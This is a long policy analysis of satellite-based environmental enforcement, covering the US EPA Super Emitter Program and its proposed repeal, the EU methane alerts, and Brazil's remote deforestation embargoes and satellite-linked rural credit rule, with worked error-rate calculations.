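A company can claim a "demonstrable error" in the same report that gives its findings. A successful claim corrects the record, but only after the company has had to investigate.

EPA's *How can owner/operators submit demonstrable error claims* describes what happens after a company submits a claim. EPA marks the event as disputed on its public map and expects to decide within three months, unless circumstances are unusual. If it accepts the claim, it removes the event from the map. Otherwise, it shows the rejection, and the company can ask for another review, which may include a site visit. EPA conducts both reviews and also cleared the original notice.

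Relevant evidence includes proof that the event did not happen, that the rate was below 100 kg an hour, or that the notifier did not use the method it named. Failing to find a leak is not enough by itself. This is reasonable because a leak can stop before anyone arrives, but it means an innocent company has to prove that nothing was leaking two or three weeks earlier. A company with continuous monitors may be able to do that, but a small one that inspects its wells a few times a year probably can't.

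EPA can also revoke a notifier's certification for changing its technology or certifying official without recertification, for illegal conduct such as trespassing, or for persistently submitting data with significant errors. A company can petition for removal only after the same notifier has sent more than three faulty notices about the same facility, and it cannot use the petition to challenge an EPA-approved method. The notifier can reply to the petition, and EPA decides. A notifier that loses its certification can apply again.

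Counting errors by facility makes the petition a weak check. If a notifier sends one notice to each of a company's 200 sites and 20 of the notices are wrong, the company still has no right to petition, because no site has received more than one wrong notice. It would have to persuade EPA to act on the agency's own finding of persistent error.

### Private observers and public enforcement

Under EPA's November 2022 draft, certified third parties would have notified companies directly. Many commenters objected, as National Law Review reported, and under the final rule third parties notify EPA, which then notifies the company. This answered part of the objection, because only EPA can now send a notice with legal force. But EPA normally relies on the third party's data rather than taking its own measurements, so a private organisation still decides where a case begins.

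Attribution errors are a serious worry for companies, and the rule gives a misidentified owner as its example of a significant error. EPA's *How do certified third-party notifiers figure out the owner(s)/operator(s)* says that notifiers are expected to rely on commercial and public sources such as state databases. These can be out of date when a site changes owners, as the Nigerian plant did. A company with nothing within 50 metres of the plume only has to report that, but one whose site is next to the real source may have to screen its whole facility and sign for the result. Withholding names until a company responds limits the damage to its reputation but doesn't reduce the cost of this work.

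Supporters argue mainly that satellites can catch leaks that scheduled inspections miss. Harvard EELP (2024) cites EPA's estimate that large, intermittent events cause almost half of the methane from the oil and gas sector. If a leak lasts 14 days and an inspector comes every 91 days, the chance of a visit during the leak is 15%. If a satellite capable of seeing the leak passes twice in those 14 days, and each pass independently has a 50% chance of clear sky, the chance of at least one clear view is 75%.

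Another reason is that remote sites are hard for officials to supervise. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform makes this point in Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA's new rule will slash planet-warming methane emissions*, and adds that US environmental law has long enlisted the public to help. Paasha Mahdavi, a political scientist, says more bluntly in KJZZ's *Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas* (2026) that the government needs other people to point out when a company is breaking the law so that it can prosecute. Opponents of the programme object to much the same reliance on outsiders.

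Both sides have a point, but the attribution problem looks fixable. EPA could allow petitions based on a notifier's error rate across all sites, and could require a second image before forwarding a notice in a crowded field. Neither change would satisfy someone who thinks private parties should not be able to trigger a legal duty.

### Postponement and proposed repeal

The State of Texas (2024) challenged the whole methane rule in a federal appeals court on 8 March 2024, the day the rule was published. As of October 2024, no third party had applied for certification, according to *EPA's Super Emitter Program* (Marsh, 2024). EPA's *Third-Party Certifications* lists only one applicant, Carbon Mapper, which applied that November. EPA approved Carbon Mapper as a notifier but still listed its method, which uses aircraft rather than satellites, as under review. Based on that listing, nobody could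 yet send a valid notice.

By March 2025 EPA was reconsidering the rule, and *Oil and Gas Regulations Powering the Great American Comeback Fact Sheet* (2025) mentioned doubts about the agency's legal authority for some provisions. In July EPA postponed the Super Emitter Program by 18 months, and in December it confirmed the delay. The October 2026 proposal would remove the programme.

EPA now says it has too little evidence about the nature and duration of super-emitter events. This concern has some basis. The very large leak that EMIT recorded in February 2026 was no longer visible six days later, so a notice arriving on day 13 would have sent the company to investigate a leak that had probably ended. But the programme would have collected the missing evidence, because every company that found a source had to report what it was and when the emissions ended. EPA postponed the programme before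 it could collect much of that evidence.

EPA also argues that its other monitoring and repair requirements should prevent most large leaks, but the same proposal would relax some of them. At low-producing or conventional well sites, for example, inspectors could look, listen and smell for leaks every quarter instead of using instruments, even though methane is invisible. *EPA's Second OOOOb/c Proposal* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that it is unclear how many of the safeguards EPA relies on would remain.

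The legal objection is that sections 111 and 114 may not authorise EPA to certify third parties or to send notices based on their reports. This matters more than the other two objections, because better data would not resolve it and a court ruling that upheld it would prevent a later administration from restoring the programme in the same form. Even after such a ruling, EPA could presumably use satellite data by asking a particular company for information under section 114 when a plume is published, but it would have to choose to do so each time.

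The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, welcomed the proposal as more workable and said it would give companies greater certainty. Two reports of the financial benefits conflict. According to National Law Review, EPA estimated $45 billion in benefits between 2027 and 2050 for the entire package of changes. Groom's *US Set to Roll Back Methane Leak Controls* reported $45 billion a year from repealing the super-emitter rule. The annual figure is almost certainly a mistake, because it would total more than a trillion dollars over the same period.

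EPA scheduled a public hearing for 16 November 2026 and set a comment deadline of 16 December, 37 days before the programme is due to start on 22 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig notes that the proposal contains no regulatory text and may be only the first stage of a longer process. Unless EPA finishes unusually quickly or postpones the programme again, the duties will take effect while the agency is still deciding whether to abolish them. They would have little effect without a notifier whose method EPA has approved. Some states run or are developing similar programmes, which a federal repeal would leave in place.

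### The European Union's alternative

The EU's methane regulation, adopted in 2024, directs satellite alerts mainly at governments. It requires the European Commission to set up a global monitoring tool that shows large methane sources, and a rapid alert mechanism for very large leaks inside and outside the EU. When a leak is in another country, the Commission can ask that country's government how it is responding. EU law doesn't require the government to order a repair, so at this stage the alert resembles one from MARS. The same regulation already requires operators inside the EU to search for leaks and repair them, and national authorities can penalise those that don't.

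The EU also has some leverage abroad, because the regulation requires importers of oil, gas and coal to provide information about methane emissions by the producers they buy from. During 2025 the US government and parts of the gas industry pressed the EU to delay or soften these import requirements. If the EU delayed only these requirements, the alerts would continue, but foreign producers would lose much of their commercial reason to act on them.

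## Brazil's land embargoes based on satellite images

Ibama, Brazil's federal environmental agency, issues remote embargoes based on satellite images, without visiting the land. A farmer under a remote embargo must stop using the cleared part of the land at once and can object only afterwards, whereas the EPA rule let a gas company keep operating while it investigated a reported leak. Ibama issues about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering some 500,000 hectares, and about half of them are remote, according to Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026).

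### Two satellite programmes

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) detects forest clearing in satellite images, and the federal environmental agency, Ibama, decides how to respond. INPE's DETER programme processes images every 15 days and alerts Ibama to new hotspots, according to Mongabay's *Brazil congress passes bill to bar use of Amazon deforestation satellite tool* (2026). DETER also covers degraded forest, where some trees still stand. INPE also runs PRODES, which is more than 30 years old and maps clear-cutting annually. The PRODES year runs from August to July, and the programme recorded 9,001 km² of forest loss in the year to July 2023.

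People do most of the detecting in both programmes. PRODES specialists interpret the images by eye and outline each clearing as a polygon, a closed shape with map coordinates, and INPE then audits the data. DETER's analysts also outline clearings by eye, but they have less time and often use coarser images. The main automated step comes later, when Ibama overlays the polygons on other maps, a fixed geographic calculation that needs no machine learning.

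### From a polygon to an embargo

Ibama has issued remote embargoes since 2016. In September 2024 a presidential decree also allowed it to put many plots under a single collective embargo if they involve the same type of offence. Ibama described the procedure in a reply to senators, which the environment ministry (Ministério do Meio Ambiente) forwarded in *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (2026).

Ibama first chooses where to look, mainly from the ministry's list of priority municipalities. The criteria for the list include at least 80 km² of clearing in the latest PRODES year and at least 160 km² over three years. These escalation thresholds apply to a whole municipality, so a farmer's chance of a collective embargo depends partly on how much the neighbours have cleared.

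Within those municipalities, Ibama checks the PRODES polygons against clearing permits in the national database Sinaflor and in some states' own records. If a state-issued permit appears in neither, lawful clearing looks illegal. The owner then has to raise this with Ibama, even though the gap is in someone else's records.

The next match is with the Rural Environmental Register (CAR), in which landholders declare their own boundaries. The register gives the name of a probable owner, but doesn't prove who owns the land or who cleared it. *O Judiciário está punindo desmatadores ilegais na Amazônia?* (Almeida, Brito and Farias, 2022) cites an estimate that about 69% of Amazon clearing takes place on registered land. The rest of the cleared land has no declared owner to notify.

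Specialists analyse the matched data before Ibama issues the embargo. Ibama did not say in its reply how many polygons the specialists reject. Because they work mainly from the same images and registers, they may repeat the errors in them.

Ibama then publishes a notice in the official gazette, with the polygons grouped by municipality, and puts a map file on its website. By December 2025, its collective notices covered 3,830 registered properties in five states and about 57,900 hectares, an average of 15 hectares per property. The first examples of illegal clearing in *Controle do desmatamento na Amazônia*, Ibama's slides for senators, were much larger, at 84 to 119 hectares.

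By law, an embargo covers only the illegally cleared area and exempts subsistence farming, but its commercial effects can be much wider. Banks refuse loans, and a separate rule applies the same PRODES map to farm credit. Slaughterhouses use the embargo lists to decide whom to buy from, and an embargo can block sales from a property even when an earlier occupant cleared the land, according to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2025), the report of a Senate subcommittee on the embargoes. A farmer with 15 embargoed hectares may therefore be unable to sell cattle raised on the other 500.

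An owner who thinks the finding is wrong can submit documents, photographs and technical reports in the administrative case that follows the embargo. Ibama then separates that plot from the collective embargo and examines the owner's conduct. This can lead to a fine, so contesting a collective embargo is risky for owners who are unsure of their paperwork.

Owners can instead apply for release by showing that the land now complies with the law. Ibama asks for an approved CAR entry and a valid clearing permit for the embargoed area. Depending on the case, it also asks for a commitment to repair the damage, proof of forest replacement and an agreement on the legal reserve, the part of a farm that must keep its native vegetation (80% in Amazon forest). State agencies are slow to analyse CAR entries, so an owner may have to wait for an agency that had no part in the embargo. Farmers told the subcommittee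 about generic refusals, unclear demands and queues they could not track.

### What 94.5% accuracy means

Ibama told the senators that PRODES has a proven overall accuracy of 94.5% and that its method minimises errors in embargoes. The figure comes from a study of one state, Mato Grosso, for 2014. Overall accuracy is the share of all checked places that the map labels correctly, including forest that is still standing. Because new clearing is rare, the figure is very weak evidence that the plots Ibama embargoes were labelled correctly. PRODES covers the Legal Amazon, an administrative region of roughly 5 million km². About 0.2% of that area (9,001 km²) was cleared in the year to July 2023, so a map showing no new clearing would have been about 99.8% accurate for that year.

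Ibama's reply cites an error analysis that found 7% omission and 1.5% inclusion. By the usual definitions, PRODES missed 7% of the cleared land, and 1.5% of the land it marked as cleared had not been cleared. The 1.5% figure supports Ibama better than the 94.5% does, because it means that 98.5% of the marked land had been cleared.

The clearing must also be illegal, which satellite images can't show. About 90% of clearing in the Amazon is illegal, according to Mongabay. Suppose PRODES marks 1,000 plots as cleared. About 15 were never cleared, 887 were cleared illegally and 98 were cleared lawfully. If checking permits removes 80% of the lawfully cleared plots (an invented figure), about 20 of them would stay on the list. The 15 uncleared plots would also stay on it, because their owners would have had no reason to get a clearing permit. Ibama would then embargo 922 plots, 35 of them (3.8%)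 wrongly. At that rate, about 145 of the 3,830 properties would be under a mistaken embargo.

With a perfect permit check, the error rate would be 1.7%, and with no check it would be 11%. The quality of the permit records therefore matters more than the last few percentage points of satellite accuracy. The calculation leaves out any errors the specialists catch, and it treats an error rate for area as if it applied to plots. Small plots probably have a higher error rate, since a slightly misplaced boundary affects a larger share of their area.

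Ibama also pointed out that its collective embargoes affect under 2% of registered properties in Acre and under 0.5% in Pará and Amazonas, and presented this as proof of precise targeting. These percentages show only that embargoes are rare, because an agency that embargoed a few farms at random could report similar figures.

The share of embargoes based on a wrong finding cannot be worked out from Ibama's reply, which does not say how many embargoes were lifted or annulled. Even that count would not be enough, because Ibama also lifts correct embargoes once the owner has put things right, and some owners may never contest a mistaken one. Visiting a random sample of embargoed plots would work better. If inspectors visited 300 and found illegal clearing on all of them, Ibama could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1%. An agent on the ground issues about two embargoes a day,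 so at that pace one person could do the survey in around 150 working days. That seems a small amount of work for a programme of this size.

### Lawsuits built on satellite evidence

Court rulings give some idea of which errors occur. In 2017 Brazil's federal prosecutors launched Amazônia Protege, a programme of civil lawsuits over PRODES clearings larger than 60 hectares. They matched the clearings with CAR and other land registers instead of relying on field inspections, and had filed 3,561 suits by 2020. Almeida and colleagues could examine 3,551 of these and found that 650 had a ruling by October 2020. They then read 68% of those rulings to identify the judges' reasons.

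| First ruling | Named defendant | No named defendant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended without a decision on the merits | 137 | 369 | 506 |
| Sent to a state court | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Prosecutors won at least in part, or settled | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Rejected on the merits | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Total | 259 | 391 | 650 |

The prosecutors succeeded in only 8% of the cases, but the satellite images were rarely the reason they failed. In 70% of the 108 rulings the researchers read on the first group of named defendants, the judge objected that the prosecutors had not attached a copy of the CAR entry or another document linking the defendant to the land. In 17% the prosecutors withdrew, mostly because they had named one person for clearing on several lots in a settlement.

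The 11 rejections on the merits are few, but they show the kinds of mistake that can also affect an embargo. In six, the judge found that CAR data did not prove who had cleared the land, and in three, that a satellite image was not enough without a site visit. Three defendants had a state clearing permit. Three, possibly including some of the same defendants, showed that intruders had taken the land or that it had changed hands before the damage. Three permits among 61 decisions on the merits is about 5%, compared with 2% in the calculation above, but the sample is far too small to establish the rate.

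The appeal court decided ten appeals in the dismissed cases with named defendants, and each time it sent the suit back to continue. It accepted satellite images and land registers as sufficient evidence for the suits to proceed. One ruling called the precision of satellite images unquestionable, a stronger claim than Ibama makes.

Where the prosecutors could not identify anyone, they asked the court to publish a notice so that whoever held the land could come forward. Lower courts dismissed 94% of these cases, usually because the suit lacked a defendant's details, and the first appeal court upheld 92% of the dismissals it reviewed. In about half of the rulings the researchers sampled, the judge added that Ibama could simply embargo the land. The Superior Court of Justice then decided six appeals in the prosecutors' favour. It held that courts could publish such notices without a prior site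 visit, because the duty to repair environmental damage follows the land and binds whoever holds it now. It sent the six cases back to the lower courts for judgment.

A follow-up study, *Cenário da punição a desmatadores ilegais na Amazônia* (Farias, Almeida and Brito, 2025), covers 2,028 rulings up to December 2023. Convictions had increased, but only 5% of them had led to payment of compensation, according to Imazon's *Convictions for illegal deforestation grow, but only 5% result in compensation paid* (2025). Courts had also rejected more cases on the merits, including at least 140 against named defendants, compared with 11 in the first study. More cases were meeting the procedural requirements, but judges evidently did not accept the evidence in some of them.

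### Notice, defence and the site visit

The subcommittee of the Senate agriculture committee concluded in December 2025 that collective embargoes imposed by published notice are illegal and disproportionate. It objected that Ibama does not notify owners individually, establish what each one did or hear their defence before the embargo takes effect. The subcommittee's chairman, Jaime Bagattoli, complained that many embargoes are based on remote sensing alone and that some had halted work on an entire property, which the law does not allow.

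Ibama answers that an embargo is a precaution rather than a punishment. It applies to the land, stops the damage and lets the forest recover. Any fine comes later, after the accused has had a chance to present a defence. Ibama argues that opening a separate case for each of thousands of polygons before acting would give people time to remove the timber and plant pasture.

That argument is strong for a fresh DETER alert, when clearing may still be under way, but weaker for the collective embargoes, which are based on the annual PRODES map. Ibama's slides describe embargoes on land cleared in 2024, and the PRODES year ends in July, so much of the clearing was already months old. Productive use typically starts three or four years after clearing, as Justice Herman Benjamin noted in one of the Amazônia Protege appeals. A few weeks' warning would therefore do little harm in many of these cases.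 A sensible rule could require prior notice for old clearings and allow immediate embargoes on recent ones.

The lack of individual notice is harder to defend. Ibama cites a law that allows notice by publication when the people concerned are unknown or have no fixed address. This describes many people who invade public forest, but all 3,830 properties in Ibama's table are in a register that it uses to identify the declared owners. Although some of those names will be false or out of date, Ibama could write to the declared owner on the day it publishes the embargo, without delaying the embargo.

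A site visit would catch some mapping errors and might show who is using the land, but it would not reveal a permit missing from a database. On-site embargoes cost 50 reais per hectare, compared with 3.54 for remote ones, and an agent can issue up to ten remote embargoes a day. Requiring a visit for every embargo would sharply reduce the number issued. Visiting only when an owner raises a plausible objection would cost far less.

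### Court orders and bills

Ibama relies on orders in ADPF 743, a constitutional case in which the Supreme Court supervises the federal government's plans against fire and deforestation in the Amazon and the Pantanal wetland. On 13 October 2025 the court suspended more than 20 lawsuits against the embargoes. On 17 November it clarified that the suspension also covered decisions already made in those lawsuits. Ibama may continue to issue embargoes as long as each owner gets a chance to respond, even if only afterwards.

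These orders are interim, pending a further decision or a ruling in a related case, ADPF 1,228. They let Ibama carry on but do not settle whether collective embargoes are constitutional. For now, owners in the suspended cases have also lost the most independent way to challenge an embargo and can only defend themselves before the agency that imposed it. The federal plan set Ibama a target of 300,000 embargoed hectares in the two regions for 2025. A target based only on area rewards volume, and publishing an error rate would help offset this.

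Congress may change the procedure. Bill 2564/2025, by the deputy Lúcio Mosquini, would originally have banned embargoes based only on satellite data, according to Correio Braziliense's *Deputado que tenta barrar uso de satélite em multa ambiental recebeu doações* (2026). The Chamber of Deputies passed a revised version on 20 May 2026. It requires Ibama to notify the owner before imposing an embargo and allow a "reasonable" time for explanations and documents (quoted in Correio Braziliense, 2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *Câmara aprova projeto de lei que proíbe embargo ambiental* described the bill as a ban in practice, but the approved text no longer contains an express ban, according to Observatório do Clima (2026), a coalition of environmental groups that opposes the bill.

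Observatório do Clima objects that prior notice would remove remote enforcement's main advantage, its speed, and would work worst on invaded public land with no identified holder. The bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Marussa Boldrin, argues that satellite images cannot replace the constitutional right to a defence. The bill has not become law. It reached its rapporteur in the Senate's constitution and justice committee on 18 August, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2025), and must still go to the environment committee.

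Bill 6531/2025 covers the release of embargoed rural land and sets rules for bringing it back into compliance. The Senate passed it on 2 September 2026 and sent it to the Chamber (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 6531, de 2025*, 2025). A third bill, on artificial intelligence in environmental protection, would require human supervision of decisions with legal effects. It cleared its first Senate committee on 4 November (Senado Federal, *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental*, 2026). Ibama could say that its specialists already provide this supervision, so the requirement would change little unless it also specified what they must check.

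### Whether embargoes reduce clearing

Annual clearing in the Amazon has fallen by half since the start of 2023, and the environment ministry stepped up remote embargoes in the same period. Márcio Astrini, who heads Observatório do Clima, says the embargoes contributed to the fall. But Ibama was also raiding illegal sites and destroying machinery, so it is impossible to tell from the national trend how much of the fall the embargoes caused.

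Embargoes could plausibly work because they cut off credit and buyers immediately, whereas offenders usually pay less than 5% of the value of their fines, according to Wallace Lopes of the environmental agents' association. Embargoes do not stop everyone, however. Ibama's presentation *Combate ao desmatamento ilegal* shows that the agency seized 52 farm machines and 72 tonnes of soya in one operation on embargoed land.

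Researchers could use the ministry's list to measure the effect of Ibama's collective notices. They could compare municipalities just above the 80 km² threshold with similar ones just below it, before and after the notices were published. They would have to allow for other measures that come with being on the list, such as extra inspections. They should also check whether clearing moved to municipalities where a collective embargo was less likely.

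## Brazil's rule refusing farm credit on satellite data

Ibama issues only a few thousand embargoes a year in the Amazon. A farm without one has been able to borrow at subsidised rates even if satellite images show recent clearing on it, according to Agência Brasil's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (2026). In December 2024 the National Monetary Council, made up of the finance and planning ministers and the president of the Central Bank, voted to close this gap. Its rule requires banks to check a list of properties with recent clearing before they lend. A farm on the list cannot get subsidised credit until its owner provides documents that justify the clearing, commit the owner to repairing the damage, or show that no clearing happened. The rule applied to larger farms for six weeks in 2026 and is due to return in stages from January 2027.

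### How a farm gets on the list

The environment ministry makes the list with the same kind of fixed overlay that Ibama uses, matching PRODES clearings to the property boundaries in the CAR register. According to the ministry's *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia*, software repairs faulty outlines, discards clearing from before the cut-off of 31 July 2019 (the end of a PRODES year), and adds up the remaining clearing inside each property.

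A farm goes on the list if its total clearing since 2019 is more than 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 hectares in the Cerrado savanna or the Pantanal wetland, or 2 hectares in the Atlantic Forest, the Pampa grassland or the dry Caatinga. A Cerrado farm that clears 1.5 hectares a year therefore passes the limit in the fourth year. If a property spans two of these regions, the higher limit applies.

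The Amazon limit matches the smallest clearing that PRODES originally mapped, according to Ministério da Fazenda's *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (2025), the finance ministry's explanation of the first amendment. For the other limits, the ministry cites only a technical note from the environment ministry. The provision that binds the banks contains no minimum area and refers them to the list. An administrative document sets the escalation threshold, as with EPA's check on emission rates.

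The minimum areas don't apply to a farm with an embargo in force or a suspended or cancelled CAR registration. Any clearing after the cut-off puts a farm with such a registration on the list. This changes little in practice, because an earlier rule already bars farm credit for these farms.

The ministry plans to refresh the register data every 15 days and the clearing data whenever INPE publishes an update. So a farmer whose declared boundary wrongly includes a neighbour's clearing could get off the list fairly quickly, provided the register accepts the correction. If the mistake is in the PRODES map itself, the farmer has to wait for INPE to correct it.

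### The papers that clear a farm

The council accepts five kinds of document. Four come from the original rule, which Ministério da Fazenda's *Voto 94/2024–CMN* (2024) explains. Banco Central do Brasil's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026) added the fifth, the state commitment.

| Document | Who stands behind it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing permit or equivalent | Environmental agency | The clearing was lawful |
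| Recovery project or regularisation commitment | Environmental agency | The owner is repairing the damage or has done so |
| Conduct agreement | Public prosecutors | The owner has agreed to put things right |
| State environmental commitment | State agency | The owner has agreed to put things right |
| Remote-sensing report | The bank | There was no clearing after the cut-off |

A farmer who cleared land illegally can borrow again after formally agreeing to repair it, so the rule works more like pressure to comply than a ban. A farmer who cleared land legally needs the permit, and some equivalent documents count only if an agency issued them before 15 March 2026. A farmer who cleared nothing has no permit to show and no damage to repair, and so can submit only the remote-sensing report.

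The requirement covers loans from funds that the government controls or directs towards farming, including rural savings deposits. A bank can still lend its own unrestricted money to a farm on the list. However, banks may extend the check to those loans through their internal risk policies, according to Legal 500's *Regularidade ambiental como condição de crédito* (2026).

### Who has to prove what

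The environment ministry says in its method note that an overlap between a clearing and a property creates no presumption of illegality, and that the clearing's legality depends on permits and other circumstances the overlay does not include. The bank must still withhold the subsidised loan until the farmer produces one of the five documents. The farmer therefore has to prove that there was no offence or agree to make amends, whereas Ibama has to prove an offence when it fines someone.

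No official decides whether the individual farmer broke the law. INPE only maps the clearing, and the authorities have analysed just 7.2% of CAR registrations, according to *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026* (Goulart, Rios and Ananias, 2026), a paper by staff of the national farm confederation, CNA. The environment ministry combines the two datasets and refers complaints about errors to the bodies that produced them. The Central Bank supervises lenders' compliance with the council's rules (Banco Central do Brasil, *Resolução CMN nº 5.081, de 29/6/2023*, 2024). The lending bank can refuse the farmer credit but cannot correct the map, change the register or rule on the clearing.

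Banks also have a reason to be overcautious. A bank is responsible if it accepts a remote-sensing report that turns out to be wrong, but when it wrongly refuses a loan, it loses some business and the farmer bears most of the harm. The credit manual sets no deadline for reviewing a farmer's documents, so a hesitant bank can also delay its decision.

The government argues that the check tests eligibility and credit risk and is not a penalty. According to Legal 500, the reasoning is that Ibama has a duty to embargo illegally cleared land, an embargo cuts the farm's income, and the borrower may then be unable to repay. If the check is not a penalty, the farmer has no right to a hearing beforehand or to the presumption of innocence.

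The credit-risk part of this argument is weak. An embargo would make a loan from the bank's own money just as risky, yet the rule doesn't cover those loans. In 2024 the finance ministry also gave a different purpose for the check, to curb illegal clearing. The eligibility part is stronger. People who apply for a subsidy usually have to show that they qualify, and nobody is entitled to cheap public credit the way a landowner is entitled to use their land. But this defence works best when an innocent applicant can easily prove their case.

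The rule affects more innocent applicants when more of the clearing is lawful. In the earlier calculation for Ibama, about 113 of every 1,000 plots on the Amazon map had either been cleared lawfully or never cleared. All 113 could be on the credit list, because it is compiled without the permit check that Ibama's procedure includes. If half the clearing in another region were lawful, about 51% of the mapped plots there would be listed although no offence had occurred.

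The government could take many of these farms off the list itself. When researchers at ESALQ, an agricultural college, studied the rule with the finance ministry, they matched clearings against permits in Ibama's databases. The ministry acknowledged that the databases lack some state permits, so a missing permit would not prove that a clearing was illegal. But if the ministry added this match to its method, farms with permits on file would not have to prove that their clearing was legal, and the state would take back part of the burden of proof at little cost.

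### A flooded farm in Rio Grande do Sul

PRODES can record a loss of vegetation that nobody caused. Roberto Bastos Ghigino, a lawyer quoted by the journalists Pastl and Loeblein, points out that land hit by the 2024 floods in Rio Grande do Sul may appear in the data even if nobody committed an offence. The farm in this example is invented, because he was describing a risk rather than an actual refusal.

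Suppose a farm in the Pampa covers 400 hectares. The council sets the date the rule starts to apply to a farm by its size in fiscal modules, a unit of land that varies by municipality. If a module is 20 hectares here, the farm measures 20 modules and comes under the rule on 4 January 2027. Suppose also that in May 2024 a river washed away 3 hectares of native woodland along its bank, and PRODES recorded the loss as clearing. That is above the Pampa limit of 2 hectares, so the farm goes on the list, although the same loss in the Amazon would not have put it there.

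In March 2027 the owner applies for a subsidised loan of R$500,000 to sow wheat in June. The bank finds the farm on the list and asks for documents. The owner has no permit because nobody cleared the land. To get the loan, the owner could sign a recovery commitment with the state agency, but would then have to repair the flood damage.

The remaining choice is a remote-sensing report, in which an expert compares images from before and after the flood to show that the woodland disappeared along the line of the river. The bank may still not accept the report, which has to prove that there was no deforestation even though the trees are gone. The bank must decide whether a flood counts as deforestation, and it is responsible for that decision. The owner can also contest the polygon with INPE, but INPE may reply that the map correctly shows a loss of vegetation.

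If the bank takes until July, the sowing season will have passed. The owner could borrow at market rates instead. If those rates are 6 percentage points higher, the loan costs an extra R$30,000 over a year, a limited harm. The harm is much greater if the bank applies the list to all its lending and the owner cannot borrow at all. The council could prevent the problem by accepting an official flood map as a sixth document.

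The errors CNA describes should be easier to settle. Goulart and colleagues report that farmers lost credit and insurance after removing an old orchard, preparing fallow land for planting, or replacing eucalyptus with coffee. An image from before August 2019 can show rows of fruit trees or eucalyptus, which are not native vegetation. Even so, the farmers found it slow and difficult to prove that they had not cleared native vegetation. CNA published these accounts on the day the rule took effect and described them as reports from previous months, so some lenders were evidently already using such data, and postponing the rule would not necessarily help their customers.

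### The case for checking before lending

Supporters of the rule can point to the amount of public money involved. MapBiomas, a land-mapping network, found that properties with deforestation or degradation alerts received R$92.4 billion in public farm credit between 2019 and 2025, about 15% of the total. A federal audit found strong signs of environmental problems in R$29.7 billion of farm lending between 2021 and 2024, according to Brasil 247's *Agronegócio recorre ao STF contra bloqueio de crédito rural para quem desmatar*. Some of the clearing behind the MapBiomas figure was lawful, and some was too small or of the wrong kind to count under the rule. Still, Brazil was subsidising many farms without first checking whether their clearing was legal.

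If banks waited for an embargo, most clearing would never be checked for a permit, because Ibama gets to only some of the farms. The credit check covers every listed farm that applies for a subsidised loan, even if no inspector has ever looked at it. The bank also asks the farmer for the permit, and the farmer is the person most likely to have a copy. Sending that copy takes a farmer who cleared land lawfully much less work than it would take the government to search the records of 26 states.

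Clearing is also concentrated on large farms, which can afford the paperwork. Nearly three quarters of the clearing identified on properties with subsidised credit was on the largest 5% of them, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *CAR a CAR* (2024). In the finance ministry's own study, 85% of the properties that the rule might bar from credit were smaller than four fiscal modules, but they accounted for only 33% of the clearing. The larger properties had therefore cleared about 11 times as much, on average, as the smaller ones. Starting with the larger properties lets the government cover about two thirds of the clearing by checking 15% of the properties.

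Lazaretti and Sambuichi, in *Crédito rural e desmatamento*, found that the share of farm credit going to deforested areas already tended to fall between 2019 and 2024, most sharply after 2021. A further fall after 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the rule works. The rule exempts loans made from banks' own money, so a large farm with good collateral can probably still borrow and carry on clearing.

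### Six weeks in force

The council has changed the start date twice. The columns show the dates in each version of the rule.

| Size of property | Resolution 5,193 (December 2024) | Resolution 5,268 (December 2025) | Resolution 5,303 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15 fiscal modules | 2 January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 4 January 2027 |
| More than 4 and up to 15 | 2 January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
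| Up to 4 | 2 January 2026 | 4 January 2027 | 3 January 2028 |

Complaints began soon after 1 April. Members of the farm caucus in Congress told Datagro, an agribusiness consultancy, that banks were blocking loans even for legally recognised areas. The caucus objected to the legal uncertainty the rule created, not to the quality of PRODES. On 12 May the council postponed the check at an extraordinary meeting. The finance ministry said it wanted to "calibrate" the rule, according to Agência Brasil's *CMN adia bloqueio ambiental no crédito rural para 2027*. In Pastl and Loeblein's *Governo federal adia para 2027 regras ambientais que travavam crédito rural* (2026), the president of Farsul, the farm federation in Rio Grande do Sul, said the system still needed adjustment and should not penalise farmers who obeyed the law.

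The government announced that applicants refused during those six weeks could apply again, so banks did refuse some, but it gave no number. The finance ministry published only percentages, not a total, for the properties that the rule might bar. Outsiders can count the farms on the environment ministry's public list, but they would need data from the banks or the Central Bank to learn how many loans banks refused because of the list and how many farmers later showed that they had not cleared land illegally. Those two figures would show whether the check mostly catches illegal clearing or mostly delays lawful borrowers.

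The Central Bank could probably publish figures on refusals under the satellite rule. At the request of Repórter Brasil, an investigative news organisation, it began releasing data on existing loans that banks had reassessed because of illegal deforestation or slave labour. Banks had cut R$50 million of subsidised credit on these grounds (Wisentainer, 2026, *Bancos cortam R$ 50 mi de crédito subsidiado ao agro por casos*). Those cuts are separate from refusals under the satellite rule.

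*Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (Wisentainer, 2026), an investigation by Repórter Brasil, describes farms in Mato Grosso that received subsidised credit and might have been refused if the check had started in January 2026 as planned. The investigation shows that the delay had a drawback, but it cannot show how many of these loans the rule would have stopped, because some owners might have produced a permit or signed a recovery commitment.

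In a second case, Banco do Brasil and the cooperative lender Sicredi financed a farm in the state of Piauí where Ibama had identified illegal clearing (Ojeda 2026, *BB e Sicredi liberaram crédito a fazenda no PI onde Ibama apontou*). Two loans totalling R$7.9 million went to a farmer whom Ibama had cited for an offence, and one of R$600,000 went to his wife. The farmer denies any illegal clearing and says the state environment agency authorised all the work in advance (Ojeda 2026, *Statements for report on fundings released by Banco do Brasil and Sicredi*). If he has a valid permit for the cleared area, it would satisfy the new check, but Ibama and the state agency might still disagree about whether the clearing was legal. An embargo would block the credit under a separate rule.

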